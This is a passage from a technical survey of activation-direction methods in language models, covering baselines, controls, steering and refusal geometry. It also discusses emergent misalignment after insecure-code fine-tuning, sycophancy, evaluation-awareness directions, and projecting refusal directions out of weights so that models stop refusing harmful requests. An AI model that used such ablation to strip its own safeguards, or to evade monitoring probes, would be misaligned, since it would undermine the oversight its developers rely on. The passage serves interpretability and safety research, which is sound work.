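This is good evidence that a raw fine-tune direction reflects training in general about as much as it reflects the trait. It is weaker evidence that opposite traits don't have opposite directions. The experiment covered one model and used an earlier version of the dataset. Neutral prompts may also fail to evoke the traits, since a question about cooking gives a spiteful model little opportunity to show spite. The "opposites" were different traits with opposing effects on behaviour, so a more direct test would train one model to be honest and another to be dishonest.

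The trait-specific part can contain surface features too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text similar in format and content to its training data. For a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, a technique that translates vectors into words returned "stocks", "options" and "investments". A direction from this model labelled "misalignment" would therefore partly represent finance. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

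### A baseline from metadata

Researchers can first check how well they can predict the labels without using activations. If a classifier given only metadata, such as each example's source, template, topic and length, does as well as the projection, the projection may contain nothing more than that metadata. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that were in a model's training data, recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier built from the surface differences between the sets. It also calls for a run with randomised labels.

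The check matters most when each class comes from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 problems to Qwen3-14B from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. But a probe for the source benchmark also scored 100 per cent, because the two sets of labels grouped the problems identically.

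They then fitted a regression to predict each activation from the source, number of answer options and response length, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong. Every deductive problem came from the same benchmark, so the regression would have subtracted any representation of deduction along with the effects of the benchmark. Accuracy would have fallen to chance whether or not the model represented deduction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may remove genuine signal, and suggest adjusting only for length and the number of options. When they compared only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options doesn't fully explain its accuracy. The experiment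 does show that the probe's 100 per cent accuracy was not evidence for distinct types of reasoning.

Metadata were less predictive in another study. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt and a user message with conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) and answering in plain prose. They used 41 such conflicts, varied the phrasing of both instructions, and tried to predict which instruction the model would follow.

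The metadata classifier predicted the outcome from which conflict the prompt contained, how each instruction was phrased and which instruction was in the system prompt. The table compares it with three predictors based on activations. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
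| Metadata only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Difference in means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Difference in means, corrected for covariance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In Llama, the best predictor beat the metadata classifier by 17 percentage points, and shuffling the labels reduced the predictor's score to about 0.5. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome that the metadata classifier lacked. But the plain difference in means did no better than the metadata classifier in any of the three models. The covariance correction works like Fisher's method, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each outcome. Differences between conflicts probably cause much of that variation, and the plain difference in means doesn't discount it.

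The 17-point gap may also be somewhat too large. The metadata classifier added up separate effects for the conflict and for the order of the instructions. It could not represent a model that always chooses prose over JSON, whoever asks for it, because the effect of the order then depends on the conflict. A classifier that included interactions between conflict and order would be a fairer baseline. The results for the other two models are less convincing than Llama's because their best readings came from tokens the model had generated, while Llama's came from the last token of the prompt. Qwen's came from the last token of the answer, when the outcome is already visible in the text.

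The surviving signal also does not seem to be a general disposition to obey the system prompt. When the researchers trained the corrected direction on one category of instruction and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b.

A metadata baseline can rule out only the surface features it includes. Noël examined a set of 400 prompts that researchers use to test directions for evaluation awareness. Length alone separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.595, but counts of individual words reached 0.993, because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests.

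On a set like this, even a meaningless direction can score well. Noël took the 204 pairs an earlier study had used to compute its direction, randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, and averaged the results. This keeps everything about the procedure except the meaning of the labels. The score was the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer, so a direction could benefit from the choice of layer and from separating the sets the wrong way round. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the meaningless directions' average scores were 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. A projection's score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of such directions, because beating an AUROC of 0.5 is too weak a test.

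However, some words are part of the disposition being measured. A sycophantic answer contains praise, so a baseline that counts words will identify it easily, and a direction that correctly represents sycophancy may not do better. Researchers should leave such words out of the baseline and include only features that could change without making the answer less sycophantic.

### A harmless model trained in the same format

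For a fine-tuned model, the natural control is a second model trained with the same recipe on harmless answers in the same format. If the first model was trained on insecure code, for example, the control is trained on secure code. Subtracting the control's shift removes the drift c common to both models. Nghiem and colleagues used a matched benign control and found that this drift can be substantial.

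Hunter and colleagues measured how much training changes behaviour when the data targets no trait. They trained three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B on data that looked like their other datasets but aimed at "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, traits still shifted about half as much as they typically did when the model was trained on a different trait. They used these models only for behavioural tests, but activations from such models would give a good estimate of c.

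The same model should write both the harmful and the harmless answers. Otherwise, the difference between the two sets will include differences in the writers' habits. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models. The changes in Llama's traits tended to follow the differences between the writer's traits and Llama's. The correlation was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but for Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance.

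On average, training on generic data made Qwen3.5-9B less caring toward the user and made it refuse slightly fewer harmful requests. A curt format might have a similar effect on how a model treats people. Subtracting the harmless model removes these changes. This is right for measuring what the harmful content contributed, but not for measuring how harmful the model has become, because users will encounter the whole change.

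### Removing the common drift

Without a matched harmless model, researchers can estimate the drift from other fine-tuned models. They average those models' shifts, scale the average to length 1 to get ĉ, and remove the component of f along it:

f′ = f − (f · ĉ)ĉ

The average should exclude the model under study, or the procedure will remove part of that model's own trait. With 24 models this makes little difference, but with three, a third of the average would come from the model itself.

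The result depends heavily on which other models go into the average. Suppose the first entry of a shift is general drift and the second is harmfulness, and the model under study has moved by (3, 4). If the other models are harmless and have moved by (3, 0) on average, the procedure correctly leaves (0, 4). If they are mildly harmful and have moved by (3, 1), it leaves (−0.9, 2.7), removing about a third of the harmfulness. This could easily happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on answers with a consistent property, such as riskiness, shifts a model in broadly shared directions, so the average shift of models trained on risky advice would probably include riskiness.

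Common drift can also be a real change in disposition. In Qwen3.5-9B, the traits that drifted most across Hunter and colleagues' training runs were largely those on which the model differed from its base version (Spearman correlation 0.88). The correlation was still 0.72 after they accounted for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of the character that the developers trained into this model. If this weakens its reluctance to help with harmful requests, removing the drift from the activations would hide an important change.

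### Adjusting for length

Length is easy to measure and often differs between the sets. In a standard pair of instruction sets for extracting refusal directions, Noël found that length alone distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.80. Researchers can choose examples of matching length, or they can estimate the effect of length and subtract it:

v(adjusted) = v − b(L̄⁺ − L̄⁻)

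where L̄⁺ and L̄⁻ are the average lengths in the two sets and b is the change in activation per token of length. They have to estimate b from differences within each set. The example below uses projections instead of full activations.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 6 |
| Harmful | 300 | 7 |
| Harmless | 100 | 2 |
| Harmless | 200 | 3 |

On average, the harmful answers project 4 units higher and are 100 tokens longer. Within each set, projection rises by 1 unit per 100 tokens, so length accounts for 1 of the 4 units and the adjusted difference is 3. A regression that ignores which set the answers came from gives a slope of 2.5 units per 100 tokens, because the slope includes some of the effect of harm. Using that slope would understate the adjusted difference as 1.5.

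Even the correct slope may remove too much if the disposition affects length. Laziness makes a model's answers shorter, for example, and flattery may make them longer by adding compliments. Adjusting for length then removes one of the disposition's effects. An alternative is to average the activations over the same number of tokens in every answer, such as the first 50. This removes the difference in length without estimating a slope, but it misses anything that appears only later.

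### The two-by-two test

The most informative control varies disposition and style separately. Researchers collect four sets of answers, harmful and harmless, each in a terse and a full version, and compute the average projection of each set. Let HT be the average for harmful terse answers, HF for harmful full ones, and NT and NF for the corresponding harmless ones. The same arithmetic appears in *SameFact* (2026), a behavioural study that varied the wording of a safety decision and the range of available actions:

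disposition effect = ½[(HT − NT) + (HF − NF)]

style effect = ½[(HT − HF) + (NT − NF)]

interaction = (HT − NT) − (HF − NF)

Suppose two directions give the following results.

| Answers | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, terse | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Harmful, full | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Harmless, terse | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmless, full | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Disposition effect** | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| **Style effect** | 0.4 | 4.0 |
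| **Interaction** | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In a study that compared only harmful terse answers with harmless full ones, directions A and B would look equally good, with differences of 5.2 and 5.0. The full design shows that A responds mainly to harm. B fails because making an answer terse moves the projection four times as far as making it harmful does.

The number of answers affects whether a small effect can be distinguished from zero. If projections within each set have a standard deviation of 2 and each set has 50 answers, the standard error is 0.28 for the disposition and style effects and 0.57 for the interaction. Direction A's style effect and interaction, both 0.4, would then be too small to distinguish from zero.

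A large interaction is also a reason to reject a direction. If the four averages were 6, 1, 1 and 1, the direction would detect harm only in terse answers and would miss a model that gives harmful advice at length, even though the disposition effect of 2.5 would seem large enough.

These results show which features of a text a direction responds to, and even the original model may represent those features. To test whether the direction tracks a trained disposition, researchers would train models on each of the four kinds of answer and run the same neutral prompts through all of them. The harmless control in the same format supplies only two of the four kinds. Each trained model counts as a single observation, so this test needs several training runs for each kind of answer.

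The same four sets can produce a better direction. If half of the harmful answers and half of the harmless ones are terse, s̄⁺ equals s̄⁻ and the style term in the decomposition cancels. This balances only terseness, so differences in topic or confidence stay in the direction unless the researchers balance those too. They should also test the direction on a style they did not use to build it.

For some traits, both sides of the contrast can be equally good answers, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) builds its examples this way. To measure how organised a model is, it contrasts starting from a loose, adaptable arrangement with first setting up fixed categories. Both are sensible, so the direction should not reflect a preference for good answers over bad ones. This doesn't work for harmfulness, because one side is worse by definition. Researchers could instead add answers that are bad but harmless,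 such as irrelevant or badly written ones, and check that these project low on the harmfulness direction.

### When style is part of the disposition

The two-by-two test assumes that style can vary while the disposition stays the same, which is doubtful for some traits. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), models that answered in an emotional or a rational style received noticeably different ratings for conscientiousness and agreeableness. A warm tone may be part of what people mean by agreeableness. If so, an "agreeable but cold" answer is less agreeable than a warm one. A researcher using the test would mistake that difference for a style effect and might reject a good direction.

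Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, which used games where a player earns more by flipping more cards or pumping up a balloon further, but risks losing everything. They extracted some risk-taking directions from instructions, such as one to flip as many cards as possible, and others from models' choices in the games. They also built twelve directions for surface features, including task wording, quantities and response format, and removed these from each risk-taking direction.

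After surface cues were removed, the directions from instructions kept 32 per cent of their original effect on the models' choices, compared with 74 per cent for the directions from choices. Most of the loss for the directions from instructions came from removing cues about quantity. These directions may mainly have represented "choose a larger number" and had little to do with risk. However, players in these games take risks by choosing larger numbers, and Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the cues may be part of the intended behaviour.

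Statistical adjustment cannot show whether the direction represents risk or quantity, because the two always rise together in both games. A game in which the larger number is the cautious choice, such as deciding how much insurance to buy, would separate them. In that game, a direction for risk should predict smaller numbers, while a direction for quantity should still predict larger ones.

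## Testing whether the direction causes the behaviour

A direction can pass every check for surface features and still have no influence on the model's behaviour. Researchers test for influence by shifting the model's activations along the direction while it generates answers and seeing whether the answers change.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at a chosen layer:

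h ← h + αv̂

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Every activation moves by the same amount, whatever its projection was before.

Projecting out, also called ablation, removes whatever lies along the direction:

h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂

Ablating the direction sets every activation's projection onto it to 0, so the activations furthest along the direction change the most. Activation capping, which the Assistant Axis study used, is a variant that changes an activation only when its projection passes a threshold.

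For example, with v̂ = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 4.8 onto v̂. Subtracting 2v̂ gives (1.4, 2.8), which has a projection of 2.8. Projecting v̂ out of the original activation gives (−0.84, 1.12), which has a projection of 0.

Ablation sets the projection to 0, which may be an abnormal value for the model. If the original model's activations average 3 along the direction, ablation pushes the fine-tuned model's projection well below that, and this alone may make its text worse. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem in their subliminal learning experiment by resetting the projection to its value in the original model.

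Ablation can also go directly into the weights, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − v̂v̂ᵀW

and its output never has a component along v̂. A fixed shift can't go into the matrix in this way because it doesn't depend on the matrix's input.

The strength α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations. A shift of length 5 is large if the activations have length 20 but negligible if they have length 500. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the shift divided by the average length of the activations at that layer.

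### Controls of the same size

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations will change its behaviour whatever the vector's direction. For example, the model may stop giving harmful advice because its output has become garbled. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with other vectors of the same length, usually a random direction, a direction orthogonal to v̂, and a direction extracted at the wrong layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to v̂, so the first two controls are nearly the same test. The wrong-layer direction is a stricter test because it comes from real differences between activations.

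Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. On new multiple-choice questions, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels had average effects near zero. These near-zero averages could come from strong effects that cancel out, because a random direction is about as likely to weaken a behaviour as to strengthen it. The effect of the real direction therefore needs to exceed the strongest control effects as well as their average.

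Vectors of equal length can also disrupt the model to very different degrees, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disruption instead. They measure it by KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the next token have moved, on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. For a small shift of strength c along v, this is approximately

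κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to shifts in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for the real direction as for a random one, the random direction needs twice the strength to cause the same disruption. A control matched for length would be too weak.

In a test of a direction against sycophancy on 128 questions, steering raised Qwen3-14B's preference for the truthful answer by 4.23 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). The test compared this increase with three kinds of control, 320 of each, all with the same KL divergence.

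| Control directions | Standard deviation of cosine similarity with the real direction | 95th percentile of effects | Controls with a larger effect than the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight main components of the activations | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same examples, signs of the differences reversed at random | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

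The real direction outperformed every random one, but some of the controls from the main components came close. Four other controls outperformed the real direction. They used the same examples with reversed signs, and each had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the real direction. These controls largely repeated the real intervention, so their success isn't evidence that unrelated directions work equally well. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting cosine similarities alongside effects. The "meaningless" directions in Noël's study of evaluation awareness also came from randomly reversed differences, so some of them may have scored well because they resembled the real direction or its opposite.

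Directions that represent something else can be stricter controls than random directions. In one experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for a task had a normalised effect of 0.544 in Qwen, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three structured comparison directions of the same length had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the task's vector had an effect of 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. With only the random control, the effect would have looked specific to the task's vector in both models.

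Even a direction that beats its controls may not represent what its label suggests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions in which option A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". They then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. Under all five reassignments, steering favoured the target meaning's original letter more than its new one. In one case, the effect was 3.00 for the original letter and −0.33 for the new one, after subtracting the effects of random directions. On a different dataset, about everyday moral judgements, steering followed the meaning instead. A researcher who never changed the answer format could not distinguish these outcomes.

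### Checking that the model still works

Steering that makes a model incoherent will reduce almost any behaviour, so researchers also need to check that the text is still coherent. Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks when choosing the steering strength. Of the 55 settings chosen with a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 still produced the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions.

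Steering also caused damage that the benchmarks did not show. With the same settings, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the test had only 64 problems and most of the individual declines could have been due to chance. A few steered answers from Llama 3.1 were still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens.

Raj also had the models write free-form answers and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate each behaviour from 0 to 4.

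| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction increased hallucination. The judge's ratings cover only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked them against human ratings. Still, an effect on multiple-choice answers doesn't guarantee the same effect on what the model writes.

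### Insecure code in four model families

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested whether steering could undo the effects of training on insecure code. Syed used a form of LoRA to fine-tune small instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Ministral 3 (3 billion), each on about 6,000 examples from Betley and colleagues' dataset.

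Syed ran 115 prompts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and recorded the final layer's activation at the last prompt token. The direction was the average activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original. In all four families, the projection onto this direction identified which of the two models an activation came from with 99.6 per cent accuracy, or one error in 230 activations.

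Syed steered the models by subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned model's activation, or adding it to the original model's, at three strengths. A program searched the answers for code, code-like syntax and references to insecure programming, which Syed calls "code spillover" when they appear in answers to non-coding questions. The table gives the number of answers with code spillover, out of 115, at the most effective strength.

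| Model | Original | Original, direction added | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, direction subtracted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | 14 | 70 | 32 | 38 |
| Llama | 4 | 4 | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| Gemma | 4 | 4 | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| Ministral | 4 | 4 | 55 | 17 | 38 |

Subtracting the direction also worked on 12 new prompts about subjects such as deception and manipulation. Across the four models, affected answers fell from 24 to 5 out of 48.

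Syed compared each direction with a random, an orthogonal and a wrong-layer vector of the same length. A direction counted as specific if every control vector produced less than half the reduction that the direction did. The directions for Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed. Gemma's failed against the first random vector, but passed against three other random vectors and against the orthogonal and wrong-layer vectors. Syed reports several random vectors only for Gemma, so it is unclear how often the other models' directions would have passed against different random vectors.

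Syed then tried to transfer directions between model families. He fitted a linear regression to predict one model's activations from another's on the same prompts, then used it to convert the direction. Six of the twelve ordered pairs of models showed reductions of 13 to 46 answers. But in all six, a random vector of the same length produced at least half the reduction, so much of the effect did not depend on having the right direction.

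Syed suggests that the receiving models may simply be sensitive to disturbance. That doesn't explain why random vectors had almost no effect in Llama when they matched the length of Llama's own direction, but a large effect when they matched the length of a direction mapped from Qwen. The mapped vectors may have been longer, which would have made their random controls stronger too.

The counts are also noisy. When Syed generated the fine-tuned Llama's answers twice without steering, 72 answers were affected the first time and 83 the second. A reduction of 51 is far larger than that difference of 11, but the smallest cross-model reduction, 13, is not much larger. Syed's threshold for calling a direction causal was a reduction of only two.

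### What the insecure-code study measured

The 99.6 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of misalignment. Syed's direction is a fine-tune direction, so separating the two sets only requires recognising which model is running. Syed also measured the accuracy on the same prompts used to find the direction.

The behavioural measure records only whether an answer contains code. The fine-tuned Qwen model included code in all 15 answers to prompts about power-seeking, but also in 7 of 15 answers to harmless factual questions and 8 of 15 answers to neutral reasoning questions. Code in an answer about geography is a fault but not a sign of harmful intent, and a model that recommended violence in plain prose would get a perfect score. Syed checked the program's code detection against human labels on 60 answers and found no errors, which shows only that it is reliable at that task. Fifteen of the 115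 prompts were also coding questions, although the paper describes the whole set as non-coding.

The effect of an intervention also depends on where it is applied. The output of a transformer's last block goes only to the output head, which converts it into scores for the next token (Billa, 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*). Syed changed this output only at the last prompt token, so the intervention could directly affect only the first token of the answer. Any later change came from the model continuing after a different first token.

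At full strength, subtracting the direction makes the fine-tuned model's average activation equal to the original model's. The steered model therefore probably begins its answer much as the original would, and an answer that begins in prose tends to continue in prose. This would also explain why adding the direction to the original model had so little effect, since that model continues as usual after the first token. Intervening in a middle layer at every token of the answer would better test whether the direction represents a lasting disposition.

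The secure-code control is harder to interpret. Syed trained another copy of Qwen on secure code with the same settings. He reports a separation of 50.0 per cent and an effect size of 0.0, compared with 99.6 per cent and 95.5 for insecure code. Syed concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data rather than the training procedure.

An effect of zero is surprising because a fine-tuned model's average shift along its own fine-tune direction is always positive. The effect size is that shift divided by the spread of the projections, so it can be 0.0 only if the shift is tiny. But Nghiem and colleagues found that even harmless mathematics training moved some models substantially. The secure-code adapter may have been inactive when Syed recorded the activations, which would make the two sets identical and the results exactly 50 per cent and 0. The adapter may also have learned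 almost nothing.

The length of the secure-code shift and the number of answers with code spillover would help to settle this, but Syed reports neither. The spillover count also matters because a model trained on thousands of examples of secure code might add code to ordinary answers too, in which case the behaviour would have little to do with insecurity. As it stands, the study is good evidence that a vector can reduce unwanted code in small models, but weak evidence that the vector represents misalignment.

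### Why steering works for some behaviours and inputs

Even when steering has the intended effect on average, it can have the opposite effect on many inputs. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the preference for the truthful answer fell by 1.5 logits or more on at least 7 of the 128 questions.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat to find out why steering is unreliable. Steering had larger effects, and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs, when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the direction. Researchers can check both properties before steering the model.

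However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap between averages and steering success across 50 behaviours. This is compatible with the earlier result because a large gap doesn't guarantee little overlap. For example, two sets with averages 8 units apart and standard deviations of 8 overlap far more than two sets with averages 4 units apart and standard deviations of 1. The 2025 study also measured the trait in written answers, whereas the earlier one measured the model's preference between two answer tokens.

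The choice of layer also matters. Billa applied the model's output head to the activations at each layer and measured how often it already gave the correct next token. Across 24 sets of simple concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover over 70 per cent of the answers in each of five other sets, but the output head recovered none and steering had no effect. The activations seem to have contained the information in a form that a difference in means could not capture, although the network might also have computed some of the answers itself. The answers were single-word facts, so the method would need adapting for a disposition that appears over many sentences.

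### Side effects on refusal

Steering a model along the direction for one behaviour often changes other behaviours too. Raj steered each of seven behaviours while measuring the other six. The cosine similarity between two directions somewhat predicted whether the measured behaviour would rise or fall, with a correlation of 0.29, but gave almost no indication of how much it would change. A low cosine similarity with a refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that steering won't affect refusals.

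*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added vector is meant to supply the trait, so that training changes the weights less to produce it. The team fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, using steering strengths from 0 to 3.

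Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals much more than hallucination. Without steering, the fine-tuned models had hallucination scores of at least 89 per cent. The table shows the results at a steering strength of 3. The figures for harmful requests come from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with such requests.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
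|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance with unsafe prompts on a different test fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on HarmBench did not change overall, but unsafe compliance on the other test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the vector's strength changed, and the text stayed coherent, so the usual checks would not have detected these changes in compliance.

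Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. However, fine-tuning on the hallucination data itself seems to have weakened refusals, and adding any large vector during training might have interfered with that learning. Training with random vectors would have tested this, but they didn't do it. Each result also comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

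### When the behaviour returns but the edit remains

Glass and colleagues tested whether a steering edit survives further training. They removed a refusal direction from the weights of five models, which reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned every weight on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1 per cent of the answers were refusals.

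After fine-tuning, refusals rose to 61 per cent, and one model returned to its original rate. Yet in all the experiments, including others that made answers shorter, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit to the weights. The amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit fine-tuning reversed.

The models must have recovered their refusals mostly through some mechanism other than undoing the edit. Glass and colleagues did not identify this mechanism or remove the direction again to test whether refusals still depended on it. The new mechanism may reuse parts of the model that already contributed to refusal.

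The outcome depended on the training. After reinforcement learning with a different dataset, refusals stayed at 7 per cent. This suggests that the behaviour returns when the training rewards it, though the two procedures differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. In either case, the edit's presence in the weights is weak evidence that the model still behaves as intended.

### What steering reveals about training

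Successful steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but training may have produced the behaviour in another way. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 2. The original model's activation is (1, 0), and fine-tuning moves it to (1, 3), so the answers become harmful. Subtracting 3 from the first entry gives (−2, 3), which adds up to 1, so the answers become harmless again. But fine-tuning never changed the first entry, so a researcher who used it to measure misalignment would record the same value before and after fine-tuning.

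Specificity controls would not reveal the mistake. A shift along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so it would not reduce harm, and the first entry would look like the right direction. To find out what training changed, the researcher has to measure the projection on new prompts before and after fine-tuning, and compare the change with that in a model trained on harmless data.

Blocking the direction during training is a more direct test of whether learning depends on it. Syed cites a method called BLOCK-EM, which blocks chosen features throughout fine-tuning and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent. The test still needs a control that blocks unrelated features, because any restriction might slow learning. If the behaviour appears despite the block, the model has another way to learn it, but it might still have used the direction if it hadn't been blocked.

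A direction can also be useful for measurement even if steering along it fails. For example, a direction at layer 20 might reflect a result computed at layer 12 that reaches the output by other routes. Changing the activation along that direction would then have no effect on the answer, even if the projection predicted the answer perfectly.

Steering can also fail because the shift is too weak, the layer is wrong, or other directions carry the same information. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test, the direction that steered less well was the better detector, so its weaker steering would have been a poor reason to discard it.

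## Checking whether one direction is enough

A direction can affect behaviour and still represent only part of a disposition. Researchers have studied this most closely for refusal. They have proposed that refusal is represented by a single direction, by a multi-dimensional cone of directions, or by a different direction for each kind of refusal.

### Refusal: one direction, a cone or eleven directions

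Arditi and colleagues (2024) proposed that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They computed this direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Projecting it out reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for other directions with the same two effects. They searched for unit vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination

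r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), for example, the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither entry is negative. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in models from three families. However, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

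A single mechanism can produce a two-dimensional refusal cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 2. A harmful request gives (1.5, 1.5) and a harmless one gives (0.5, 0.5). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1.5) for the harmful request, which adds up to 1.5, so the model no longer refuses. Projecting out (0, 1), or any direction between the two, also stops the refusal. Adding two units of any of these directions to the harmless activation raises its sum from 1 to at least 3, so the model refuses. The whole quarter-plane is therefore a refusal cone in a model whose decision depends only on the sum.

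Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues projected one of two perpendicular refusal directions out of the activations, the activations also became less aligned with the other direction in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which holds if projecting out either direction leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

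The researchers trained directions to meet this condition as closely as possible. Several of these directions still affected refusal, although the later ones were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four or more of them together had a larger effect than projecting out the original difference in means. This result is better evidence than the cones are that several things contribute to refusal. But the search depended partly on the original direction, because the researchers had used it to generate the example answers.

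In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned incomplete questions or requests the model couldn't fulfill. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

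The choice of prompts could have raised or lowered these similarities. Ten of the directions share the same pool of harmless prompts, which tends to make them more alike because any peculiarity of that pool affects all ten. But the prompts that called for a refusal came from several datasets, so differences in format may have made the directions less alike.

Joad and colleagues found that adding a direction had much the same effect whichever one they used. Before steering, Gemma refused half of the test prompts that called for a refusal and half of the harmless ones. With any of the 11 directions, it refused at least 92 per cent of each. Because Gemma refused nearly everything at that steering strength, the refusal rates could differ only slightly between directions. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which hardly changed the refusal rate.

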